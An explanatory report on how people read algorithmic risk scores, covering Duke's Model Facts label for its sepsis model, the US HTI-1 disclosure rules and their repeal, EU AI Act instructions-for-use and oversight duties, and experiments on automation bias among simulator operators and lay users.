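The caseworkers in Wildeman's study show how telling workers only that a model lacks context could backfire. Every model lacks context, so a worker can use that advice to dismiss any score she dislikes. It would be better to name the missing facts and ask her to check whether any of them applies to the family. Dismissing useful scores could harm children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, found that child injury-related hospitalisations fell by 21% when workers had algorithmic support.

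Much of this advice won't work for users who have little information of their own. A bail judge with five minutes can't search county records, but if she knows that the PSA covers only age and criminal history, she can at least ask the defence about the defendant's job and family. A detective who receives one name from a face search has no file to check the match against. Telling him what the software leaves out will help only if he is required to find some of that information before he makes an arrest.

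## Required contents: hospital model labels and the EU's instructions for use

Allegheny County decided for itself what to tell its screeners about the risk score, but for some other systems regulators have listed what developers must disclose. A US rule that applied from January 2025 required health-record software to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with it, though the government has since decided to abolish that list. Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain, but it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The disclosures on both lists have two kinds of reader who need different information: the organisation that buys a system and the person who reads its scores.

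### The label that Duke wrote for clinicians

A team at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina built a model that predicted, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team wanted doctors to use it to start early conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that someone then asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

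That would have been dangerous. The model learned from patients whom the hospital had treated, so a low score can mean that similar patients usually survive because they get intensive care. Researchers at Microsoft had already found this problem in a model of pneumonia deaths. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who kept these patients out of intensive care because of their low scores would have denied them the treatment that made the scores low.

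The Duke team put a warning against this use on a one-page fact sheet, which *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes as probably the first of its kind in health care. The warning names a decision that doctors must not base on the score, and they can follow it without understanding the model.

Sendak and colleagues developed the idea into a "Model Facts" label, laid out like food and drug labels. It was meant to show clinicians how and when to use a model's output and when not to. Their example was the model behind Sepsis Watch, Duke's system for detecting sepsis in the emergency department. An early version of the label appears in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, a case study by Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019). The table condenses that version and adds who could act on each part.

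| Part of the sheet | Content for the sepsis model | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Estimates the probability that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours | Clinician |
| Performance | AUROC of 0.882 on older records and 0.943 on a later six months; no prospective result yet | Buyer or statistician |
| Directions for use | Use it to pick out patients for further assessment, not to diagnose sepsis or guide treatment | Clinician |
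| Before use | Test the model on local data | Hospital |
| Warnings | Nobody has evaluated it in intensive care; it learned to find the first episode of sepsis in a stay; it gives no reasons for a high score | Clinician, except the last |
| When to stop | Staff raise concerns, or performance deteriorates | Hospital |

Two of the warnings are easy to follow, because a nurse knows which ward she is on and can look up whether the patient has already had sepsis during this stay. The warning that the model gives no reasons applies to every alert, so it doesn't help her decide which ones to trust, much as the Wisconsin court's caution about trade secrets gave the judge little help. Some of the instructions are for managers, even though the single page was written for clinicians. A nurse on a night shift can't test the model on local data, for example.

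### Which performance figure helps with an alert

The only performance figure on the early sheet was the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Sendak and colleagues themselves point out that the AUC gives no guidance on what to do to a clinician who has just received an alert, because it doesn't account for how common the condition is or show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

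According to the case study, Sepsis Watch displayed patients in red if their risk score was above 60%, and at that threshold the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, was 20%. The sheet describes the model's output as a probability, so a nurse who sees 60% would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the patient is more likely than not to develop sepsis. The sentence "about one red patient in five has or will develop sepsis" would probably help her more than both AUC figures.

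She would also need the right base rate to compare it with. The case study mentions that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop sepsis, but that rate covers a whole hospital stay, while the model predicts only four hours ahead. Presumably far fewer patients in the emergency department develop sepsis in any four hours. Someone who compared the figure for red alerts with the one-in-five rate might decide that an alert means nothing, because the share seems to be the same with or without it. A label should give the base rate for the same patients and the same period as the prediction.

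The 2020 label added the positive predictive value, and the current template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has a column for prevalence, another word for the base rate. It also has entries for the positive predictive value when the model catches 60% of cases, and for the share of cases caught when 20% of alerts are right. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the positive predictive value is 20% when the model catches 60% of cases. The model then catches 36 of the 60 and raises 180 alerts, 144 of them false. A committee needs to know this trade-off to choose a threshold. Clinicians then need the figures for the threshold in use, which may not match either of the two points on the template.

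### The nurse saw the screen and the physician got a phone call

At Duke, a nurse from the rapid response team watched Sepsis Watch on a tablet and telephoned the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. The physician decided on treatment but never saw the score on a screen. The hospital chose this arrangement after an earlier alert system failed. That system's pop-up had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications.

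The nurse could read a label on the tablet, but the physician heard only a risk category over the phone. The team gave talks at faculty meetings instead, but found that many physicians were still unaware of the system in the first weeks. Sendak and colleagues had raised the general problem in 2020, asking how to present a label when users can't easily tell that a model was involved, for example because the alert comes as a text message.

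Besides the label, the nurses got one-to-one training from members of the team during their shifts in the first two weeks. Sendak and colleagues observed in the case study that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early on and adjusted over time. This is encouraging, but the observation comes from the people who built the system, and it doesn't show whether the label, the training or a few weeks of false alarms led clinicians to adjust.

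Duke was also an unusually favourable setting because the same institution built the model, wrote the sheet, trained the nurses and monitored the results, whereas most hospitals buy their models from a vendor. Sendak and colleagues wanted each hospital that adopts a model to produce a new label with local performance figures and have it approved by a committee like those that oversee medicines.

### The US list of source attributes

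In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, made disclosures of this kind mandatory. Its rule, known as HTI-1, applied to developers of certified health-record software, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool supplied with the software, and to assess and reduce the risks of their tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) groups the attributes into nine categories, including the tool's purpose, training data, uses to avoid, external validation and update schedule. The rule cited the Model Facts label several times, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

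Users were supposed to be able to read the attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to provide a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A developer could therefore comply by putting a link in the software, and a doctor who never clicked it would see the same alert as before, with no description.

Duke had to enlarge its label to cover the list. The current template has about 50 headings, plus a performance table with 36 cells. Only 14 of the headings come under uses and warnings, the two parts that offer clinicians the most direct guidance. The new headings include the steps taken to ensure fairness during procurement, the criteria for updating the model, and who paid for its development. A hospital has good reasons to ask about all of these, but they are of little use to a doctor treating a patient.

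In December 2025, less than a year after developers had to comply, ONC proposed removing the whole list. Its main reason, according to Healthcare Dive, was that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirements had improved patient care. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the wider proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association was among those who asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. California's attorney general also commented on these requirements, comparing the attributes to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026).

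ONC proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, still removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). These removals take effect on 28 December 2026. ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules. Until then, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. They can use a voluntary format such as the Coalition for Health AI's *Applied Model Card*, but vendors can refuse.

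### Whether anyone reads the labels

ONC's argument from missing evidence is weaker than it sounds. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made this argument, and a hospital that rejects a bad model after reading its label has no reason to publish that decision. But supporters of the list also have no evidence that it worked.

Sendak and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would read or understand their label. They offered it as a draft that needed rigorous evaluation, and contrasted it with the "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines, which researchers had tested in several randomised trials.

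Clinicians' stated preferences are better documented. In the interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants warned that staff may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is hard to reach or badly presented. They wanted it available inside the software at all times, and they wanted practice sessions. They also complained about developers' jargon and suggested familiar statistical terms instead, such as P values and false positives. The term "false positive" would help with an alert because it prompts clinicians to ask how many alerts are false, but a P value would not, since it only indicates how easily chance could have produced a study's result.

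These are opinions about what would be useful, and people don't always open the documents they ask for. A better test would be easy to run. Software can record how often users open a label. A hospital could also show some wards the full label and others a single line beside the alert, then compare how staff respond to correct and incorrect alerts.

### Article 13, item by item

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply "instructions for use" containing similar information. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, public benefits, policing and courts, and the requirement applies to these from 2 December 2027. It applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

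The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text, which requires the instructions to be concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, so the deployer of the benefits tool in the first section would be the agency, not the caseworker. The next table lists the five items most relevant to reading a score, with made-up entries for that tool.

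| What Article 13 requires | What a provider might write | What the caseworker would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Selects claims for checking | May I refuse a claim because of a flag? |
| Accuracy, and circumstances that could affect it | Catches 80% of improper claims and clears 90% of proper ones; results depend on how many claims are improper | How many flags are right in this office? |
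| Risks from foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse | Staff may refuse flagged claims without checking them | What should I check first? |
| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Wrongly flags more claims from people with irregular earnings | Which documents would explain irregular earnings? |
| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | A flag means that the score passed the threshold | What did the tool not know about this claim? |

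All five entries are true, and a provider could reasonably argue that they comply. But they leave out information, most clearly about accuracy. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's accuracy "including its metrics" but doesn't specify which metrics, so a provider can give the two figures in the table and omit the one a caseworker needs, the share of flags that are right.

The provider alone can't calculate what share of flags are right, because that depends on the local base rate. But it can foresee that the base rate will vary, which makes this a known circumstance that affects how reliable a flag is. Good instructions would include a small table showing what percentage of flags are right when 1%, 5% or 20% of claims are improper (7%, 30% and 67% for this tool). The item on interpreting the output arguably requires this already. The words "where applicable" give a provider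 some room to disagree, although it is hard to think of a score that needs no interpretation.

The item on misuse could produce the best warnings. The Act counts misuse as foreseeable if it follows from predictable human behaviour, such as refusing a claim because the system flagged it. Using a mortality score to allocate intensive-care beds also became foreseeable once someone had asked about it. A provider will probably write a better entry by watching people use its system for a week than by asking its lawyers.

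Figures for particular groups are harder for a caseworker to use. If the tool wrongly flags more claims from one ethnic group, she can't discount the flags for its members, just as a Wisconsin judge can't take points off minority defendants' scores. The agency can use such a figure to demand a better model or decide not to buy the tool. The caseworker can act if she knows the cause of the errors, for example that the tool mistakes irregular earnings for undeclared income.

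The remaining items cover the provider's contact details, technical features that help explain the output, the data, planned changes, oversight measures, hardware and maintenance, and logging. Most of these are for the people who buy and run the system. A non-binding recital to the Act encourages providers to add examples of the system's limits and of uses to avoid. Those examples would be closer to what a caseworker needs.

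### What the Act asks of the people who oversee a system

Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The form must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

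Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because awareness may not change what they do. The Wisconsin court's warnings did not change former jurors' bail decisions, and most students in Jones and colleagues' experiment followed a chatbot whose errors they had noticed. A provider could plausibly meet this part of Article 14 with a paragraph on automation bias in the manual, and the wording doesn't require anyone to check whether users over-rely less afterwards.

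The power to override is more concrete, but the Act does not specify how much effort an override may take. In Allegheny County, supervisors could depart from the high-risk default only with a written justification. An agency could go further and demand a page of reasons for each override while letting staff accept a flag with one click. Staff could still override flags, but they would probably do so less often.

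Article 14 requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from security footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not protect someone in Robert Williams's position. Two people who compare the same pair of photographs can also make the same mistake about a lookalike. Article 26 adds that police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match. As in Michigan, the protection this offers depends largely on what counts as additional evidence.

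Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must monitor how the system works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to the provider's instructions, which can give those instructions real force. If they prohibit refusing a claim because of a flag, the agency must take measures to prevent this, and a caseworker can point to the rule when a manager tells her to work faster.

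The people assigned to oversee a system need not be the people who use it. An agency could appoint and properly train a small team to review the benefits tool every month, while hundreds of caseworkers open flagged claims with no training. It is debatable whether this would satisfy the Act, because the caseworkers interpret the output and can override it.

The more general duty in Article 4 might have covered them. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI systems have sufficient "AI literacy", without specifying a syllabus or a test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with one for itself and national governments, which would only have to encourage such training. Agencies would still have to train the people they assign to oversee high-risk systems, as Article 26 requires. A weaker Article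 4 would matter more for staff who use other AI systems, or who use a high-risk one without formally overseeing it.

### Who writes the version for the caseworker

The AI Act does not require anyone to write guidance for caseworkers. The provider writes instructions for the agency, which must train its overseers and make sure that staff follow the instructions. In practice, the agency is left to turn those instructions into guidance caseworkers can use, and it may have no one who knows how to do that.

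The agency needs three figures to estimate how often the tool's flags are right. Two are in the instructions: the tool catches 80% of improper claims and wrongly flags 10% of proper ones. The third is the base rate, the share of all the agency's claims that are improper, which the agency has to estimate itself. Checking only flagged claims would give far too high a figure, so investigators have to check a random sample of all claims. If they check 400 and find 20 improper, the base rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which means that between 20% and 38% of flags are right. That range is wide, but it is good enough to correct a caseworker who has heard that the tool is 90% accurate and believes that nine flags in ten are right.

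The rest requires people who know the work. They have to list what information about a claim the tool lacks, decide what staff must check before refusing one, and revise the guide when the provider changes the model. The provider doesn't have most of this information, so a longer Article 13 would not help much.

The European Commission could issue guidelines on what a deployer should give its staff, but so far it has concentrated on helping organisations work out whether a system is high-risk at all. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, more than three months after the original deadline. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the compliance obligations was still to follow. The Commission planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026,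 according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Comparing vendors and writing for auditors

A fixed list of contents helps buyers compare tools. With free-form documents, one vendor can advertise that its tool is 89.5% accurate and another that its tool catches 80% of improper claims, and the two figures can't be compared. Hospitals can't rely on the device regulator for the missing information. Many of their tools don't need clearance, and The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis in which most of the public summaries behind a common type of device clearance lacked details of study design, sample size or patients' demographics.

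Labels with the same fields can still be hard to compare, though. The benefits tool wrongly flags 10% of proper claims. Suppose a worse tool catches just as many improper claims but wrongly flags 15% of proper ones. If the first vendor tested its tool where 5% of claims are improper and the second where 20% are, their labels would show that 30% and 57% of flags are right, and the worse tool would look almost twice as good. AUC does not depend on the base rate in this way, so it is one of the better figures for comparing vendors, even though it helps a clinician least. A label meant for both uses has to include AUC, the share of flags that are right and the base rate, and explain who should use which figure.

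The case for accountability is stronger. A required heading makes an omission visible. With one, the hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model would at least have seen an empty box beside "external validation". Duke disclosed on its own early sheet that prospective results were still to come. If something goes wrong, a written statement of purpose also makes it possible to tell whether the vendor oversold the tool or the hospital misused it.

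Michael Craige, a company founder, defends the US list on these grounds in The Regulatory Review, arguing that it was never mainly for clinicians and that ONC failed to see its value to procurement officers and quality committees. He concedes a lot, because Duke had designed its label for front-line clinicians and the rule required plain language for end users. His argument also doesn't fully answer ONC, which looked for benefits such as the removal of deficient algorithms and the testing of models on local data. Institutions make those decisions, and ONC found no public evidence of them either.

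The objection that such documents end up written for auditors has some support. Developers had to supply 31 attributes, whether or not these mattered to the person reading an alert, and could put them behind a link. In Europe, providers also have a legal reason to write defensively. Hogan Lovells points out that under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose AI system may count as high-risk unless its instructions and marketing consistently exclude high-risk uses, so the safest course for a provider is to exclude all such uses in broad terms. If an employer has bought a chatbot to sort applications, a recruiter who reads that it is "not for use in employment decisions" learns nothing about how it goes wrong.

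None of this justifies abolishing the lists, because a hospital or agency can't write an accurate guide for its staff without the vendor's figures. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians raised a similar objection with ONC, that they would now have to vet AI themselves. A large hospital system can probably still get the figures by making them a condition of purchase. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to employ someone who could calculate the figures from its own records.

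## Being told that automation fails and seeing it fail: cockpit and control-room experiments

Hospital labels, the Wisconsin advisement and the EU's instructions for use all tell people that a system can be wrong. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators have asked whether such a statement works as well as practice in which the system makes mistakes. In their experiments, participants can check the automated advice against instruments that show the true state of the machine, and the researchers can record who checked.

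### The simulated control room

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several of these experiments on a simulation called AutoCAMS. The participant looks after a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within a target range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated assistant then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair.

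Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Each reading stays visible for only ten seconds, so the software logs what each participant looked at and when. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. But participants must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, which leaves them less time for checking.

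Users have an easier task here than in a courtroom or a benefits office, for two reasons. If someone follows a bad diagnosis and orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red, so they soon find out. The participants, all engineering students, had also practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours before they used the assistant, so they understood the machine far better than a judge understands COMPAS.

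### How far a warning went

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, randomly assigned 56 students to four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three had automated assistants that took over different amounts of the repair work. They told these three groups that the assistant was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The assistant then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly.

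Of the 42 people with an assistant, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people working by hand identified the same fault correctly. The wrong advice therefore misled people who could probably have found the answer themselves. The 2023 mammography experiment had no unaided group for such a comparison.

People who used the assistant still did better overall. They correctly diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults, compared with about 91% for people working by hand. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with the assistant and 17.3 without it.

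A flight simulation in the United States produced more errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. The researchers told those with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information but that their other instruments were always accurate, so they should have followed the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

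The aid's directions contradicted the instruments on six occasions, and participants followed them an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed them every time, and only one person never did. The aid also failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for those who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

They remembered the warning, and all of them recalled that the instruments were accurate. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

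Neither experiment included people who had an aid but got no warning, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. But participants still made many errors, even though accurate information was on the screen or available with one click.

### Practice sessions with built-in failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) added failures to the training. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, participants who had never seen the assistant fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In all, about five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis, too few to compare the groups' error rates reliably.

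In an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers, from 2006, participants who had encountered false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the readings no more often while the assistant was silent. They had learned to question its diagnoses but still assumed that nothing was wrong when it gave none.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested the reverse case with another 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They told everyone that the assistant could fail and warned them to cross-check. During training, the assistant missed two of ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. The students had to record every fault and got feedback on their records, so they could not overlook the ones the assistant missed. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced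 14 faults. The assistant missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only told that the assistant could fail | Told, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

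The figures for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. The groups were tiny, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been told were doing almost as well as the others, because they had learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the warning. The other group had that experience earlier, in training, when a missed fault did no harm.

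Students who had learned to look for missed faults still made commission errors, accepting the false diagnosis about as often as students who had not.

### Why the lesson is so specific

The students were sensible not to generalise from the assistant's missed faults to its diagnoses. During training, it missed two faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight, which gave them reason to doubt only its alarms. Bahner and colleagues think it desirable that people can tell an assistant's functions apart, since they need to do so to trust each function as much as it deserves. They contrast this with older research in which distrust spread from one part of a system to another.

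Checking a diagnosis is also a different activity from watching for missed alarms, so practising one doesn't give operators practice in the other. A diagnosis appears at a particular moment and tells the operator which readings to open. When an alarm fails to sound, nothing prompts the operator to check, so they have to keep scanning the readings during quiet periods. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people might rely on.

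For the benefits tool in the first section, this would mean showing caseworkers both proper claims that the tool flagged and improper claims that it missed. But seeing the missed claims could lead caseworkers to spend far more time on checking than people do in the simulator, where extra scanning takes a few clicks a minute. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged claims are improper, so a caseworker would have to open about 86 files to find each one. An agency might do better to have investigators check a random sample.

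### The first wrong diagnosis and the second

The missed-alarm experiment does not show whether experiencing a false diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They told all the students that the assistant was not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

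| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This time the earlier failure was of the same kind as the one in the test, unlike the missed alarms, and commission errors fell. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level if one more person in the second row had followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues described the same experiment again in their 2012 article, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

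How many correct diagnoses people had seen in a row made no significant difference. Those who had seen 20 did no worse than those who had seen five, although the researchers had expected a long run of good advice to make people careless.

The students' ratings of their trust in the assistant also fell sharply after an early failure, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen an early failure kept checking more than the others for the whole session, even after their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. An agency that asked only about trust would have missed this lasting effect.

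It is not clear how long the checking would last. In this experiment, the longest stretch between the early failure and the final one was about two hours of work, but a caseworker might go months between a training day and a case where the lesson matters.

### Checking without noticing

Some people follow wrong advice even after checking it. Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment with the manual group, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the figures contradicted the assistant, but those who missed it did not. They apparently checked the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

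Another possible explanation was that these people saw the contradiction and decided to believe the assistant anyway. To rule this out, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown.

Of the 11 students who accepted the assistant's advice, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three, for instance, said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the assistant and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

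The students answered after deciding, so some may have unconsciously adjusted their memories to fit the decision. Still, only 4 of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings.

This is a problem for any guide that tells people to verify a score before acting on it, because a person can follow the instruction and learn nothing. A caseworker can open a payslip, tick "checked" and refuse the claim without taking in what it shows. A form that required her to enter the earnings on the payslip and say whether they explained the discrepancy would probably make this harder, but none of these experiments tested one.

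### "Cannot be prevented by training or instructions"

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's much broader review of this research, concludes that automation bias occurs in beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to rule out most of what this section has described and, read literally, would make most interpretation guides pointless.

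Yet an experiment published ten years earlier had found some benefit from training. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and a colleague compared two-person crews with people working alone. They also varied the training and whether participants were prompted to verify the aid's directives. Training that focused on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

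The two claims are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Skitka and colleagues found that one type of error decreased while the other persisted. Even after a live demonstration, 2 of the 44 students in the Berlin experiment followed the second wrong diagnosis. No training in these experiments eliminated automation bias, so an agency shouldn't rely on training where a single error would be disastrous.

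Despite the review's wording, training may still help. Manzey, one of the review's two authors, also co-wrote the paper by Reichenbach and colleagues that same year, which concludes that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The phrase "cannot be fully prevented" would have described the evidence more accurately in the review.

The crew experiment also complicates the contrast between telling and showing. Its training taught crews about the bias and still reduced commission errors. This may be because the training covered the user's mistake as well as the machine's. People who are told only that the aid may be wrong have to work out what to do about it. If they also learn that people tend to follow an aid even when their own instruments contradict it, they know to watch for that contradiction.

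That would also explain why omission errors did not fall, since there is no such moment when the aid stays silent. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, students who had only been warned opened readings during quiet periods, but those who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more and were far more likely to notice the first missed fault. The evidence that demonstration works better than explanation is therefore fairly strong for omission errors. Both seem to reduce commission errors, but these experiments did not compare them directly.

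In the same study, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce, and to follow directives that other information contradicted. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a second person to catch errors. The EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match is somewhat better than relying on a crew, whose members can each assume that the other has checked.

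Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which professional pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Accurate advice from an automated aid improved their decisions, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than those given none, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. If the same is true in court, a bail matrix that prints a recommendation needs more careful checking than one that prints only the scores. But the evidence is mixed, since Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between assistants that only diagnosed a fault and those that also planned or carried out the repair.

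### When there is no gauge to check

After the automation failed, the Berlin students learned to check the readings, which showed whether it was right. Many people who use scores have no equivalent check. A bail judge, for example, has no reading that shows whether the defendant will come back to court.

Seeing a system fail gives people a reason to check it, but two experiments from earlier sections suggest that this helps only if they can find something the system got wrong or did not take into account. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who had seen the chatbot fail four times still adopted its next answer when they could check it only against their own reasoning. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, feedback on past defendants had at most a small effect on the former jurors.

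Demonstrated failures could also do harm when users have no information against which to check the system's output. In the simulator, a student who doubted a correct diagnosis could check the readings and be reassured. A judge who has just seen ten striking errors by a risk tool can only trust it less in general, and will then reject good predictions along with bad ones. Practice with failures therefore seems best suited to people such as the Allegheny screeners, who can look up a family's records, and to detectives who can check an alibi.

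People also need feedback to learn from an aid's failures. The flight-simulation participants met six wrong directives and six missed events during the experiment, yet they kept making errors. The researchers gave them performance feedback after the practice flights but describe none during the experiment, so many participants may never have realised that the aid had misled them. They were also busier than the Berlin students, which may also help explain the errors. Most users of scores similarly lack feedback. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant because of a low ranking, for example, never sees that person at work. An agency that wants its staff to see the system fail will usually have to collect past cases whose outcomes it knows.

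Users can't discover every kind of error by practising on past cases. Suppose a doctor had practised on old cases with the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, checking each score against what the patient had cost. She would have found the algorithm usually right and trusted it more, even though it was passing over sick Black patients. Her check would have missed this because it used cost as a stand-in for illness, just as the algorithm did.

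## Written limits and short tutorials tested on lay users

The Berlin students trained for hours before they worked with an automated assistant. A recruiter or caseworker who starts using a scoring system is more likely to get a page of text or a few minutes of instruction. Researchers have tested guidance of that length on students and online participants, and it comes in four types:

- A general caution tells users that the system makes mistakes.
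- An overall accuracy figure tells them how often it is right.
- A named region of failure tells them on which kinds of case it does badly.
- Practice with feedback lets them try some cases and then shows them the right answers.

Useful guidance would get people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. Surprisingly few of the experiments measured both.

### Disclosing a specific weakness

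Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether lay users judge a system better when they know one of its limitations. In October 2025 they recruited 418 people in the UK to look at the output of an AI system that checks skin lesions for melanoma. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the model had learned from. They then used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction and estimate its accuracy.

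The introduction came in five versions. One had no examples, another had two confident predictions, a third had two unconfident ones, and a fourth had one of each. The fifth had one of each plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

People who saw mixed examples and the warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw neither, by about 73 to 67 out of 100. They also estimated the system's accuracy about 6 points higher. Their trust differed by only about 2 points from that of people who saw the same kind of examples without the warning. That difference could easily be chance, so much of the increase in trust may have come from the examples.

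It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the system's performance. On three of them, the gap between trust and performance differed between the group with the warning and the group without examples, and the researchers call their hypothesis partly confirmed. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so it could not measure how often people relied on the system too much or too little.

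The warning would have been hard to act on anyway. A user who knows that blurring can change a prediction still can't tell whether a particular photograph is blurred enough to matter, or whether its melanoma score is too high or too low. The reliability score on each case was closer to being usable.

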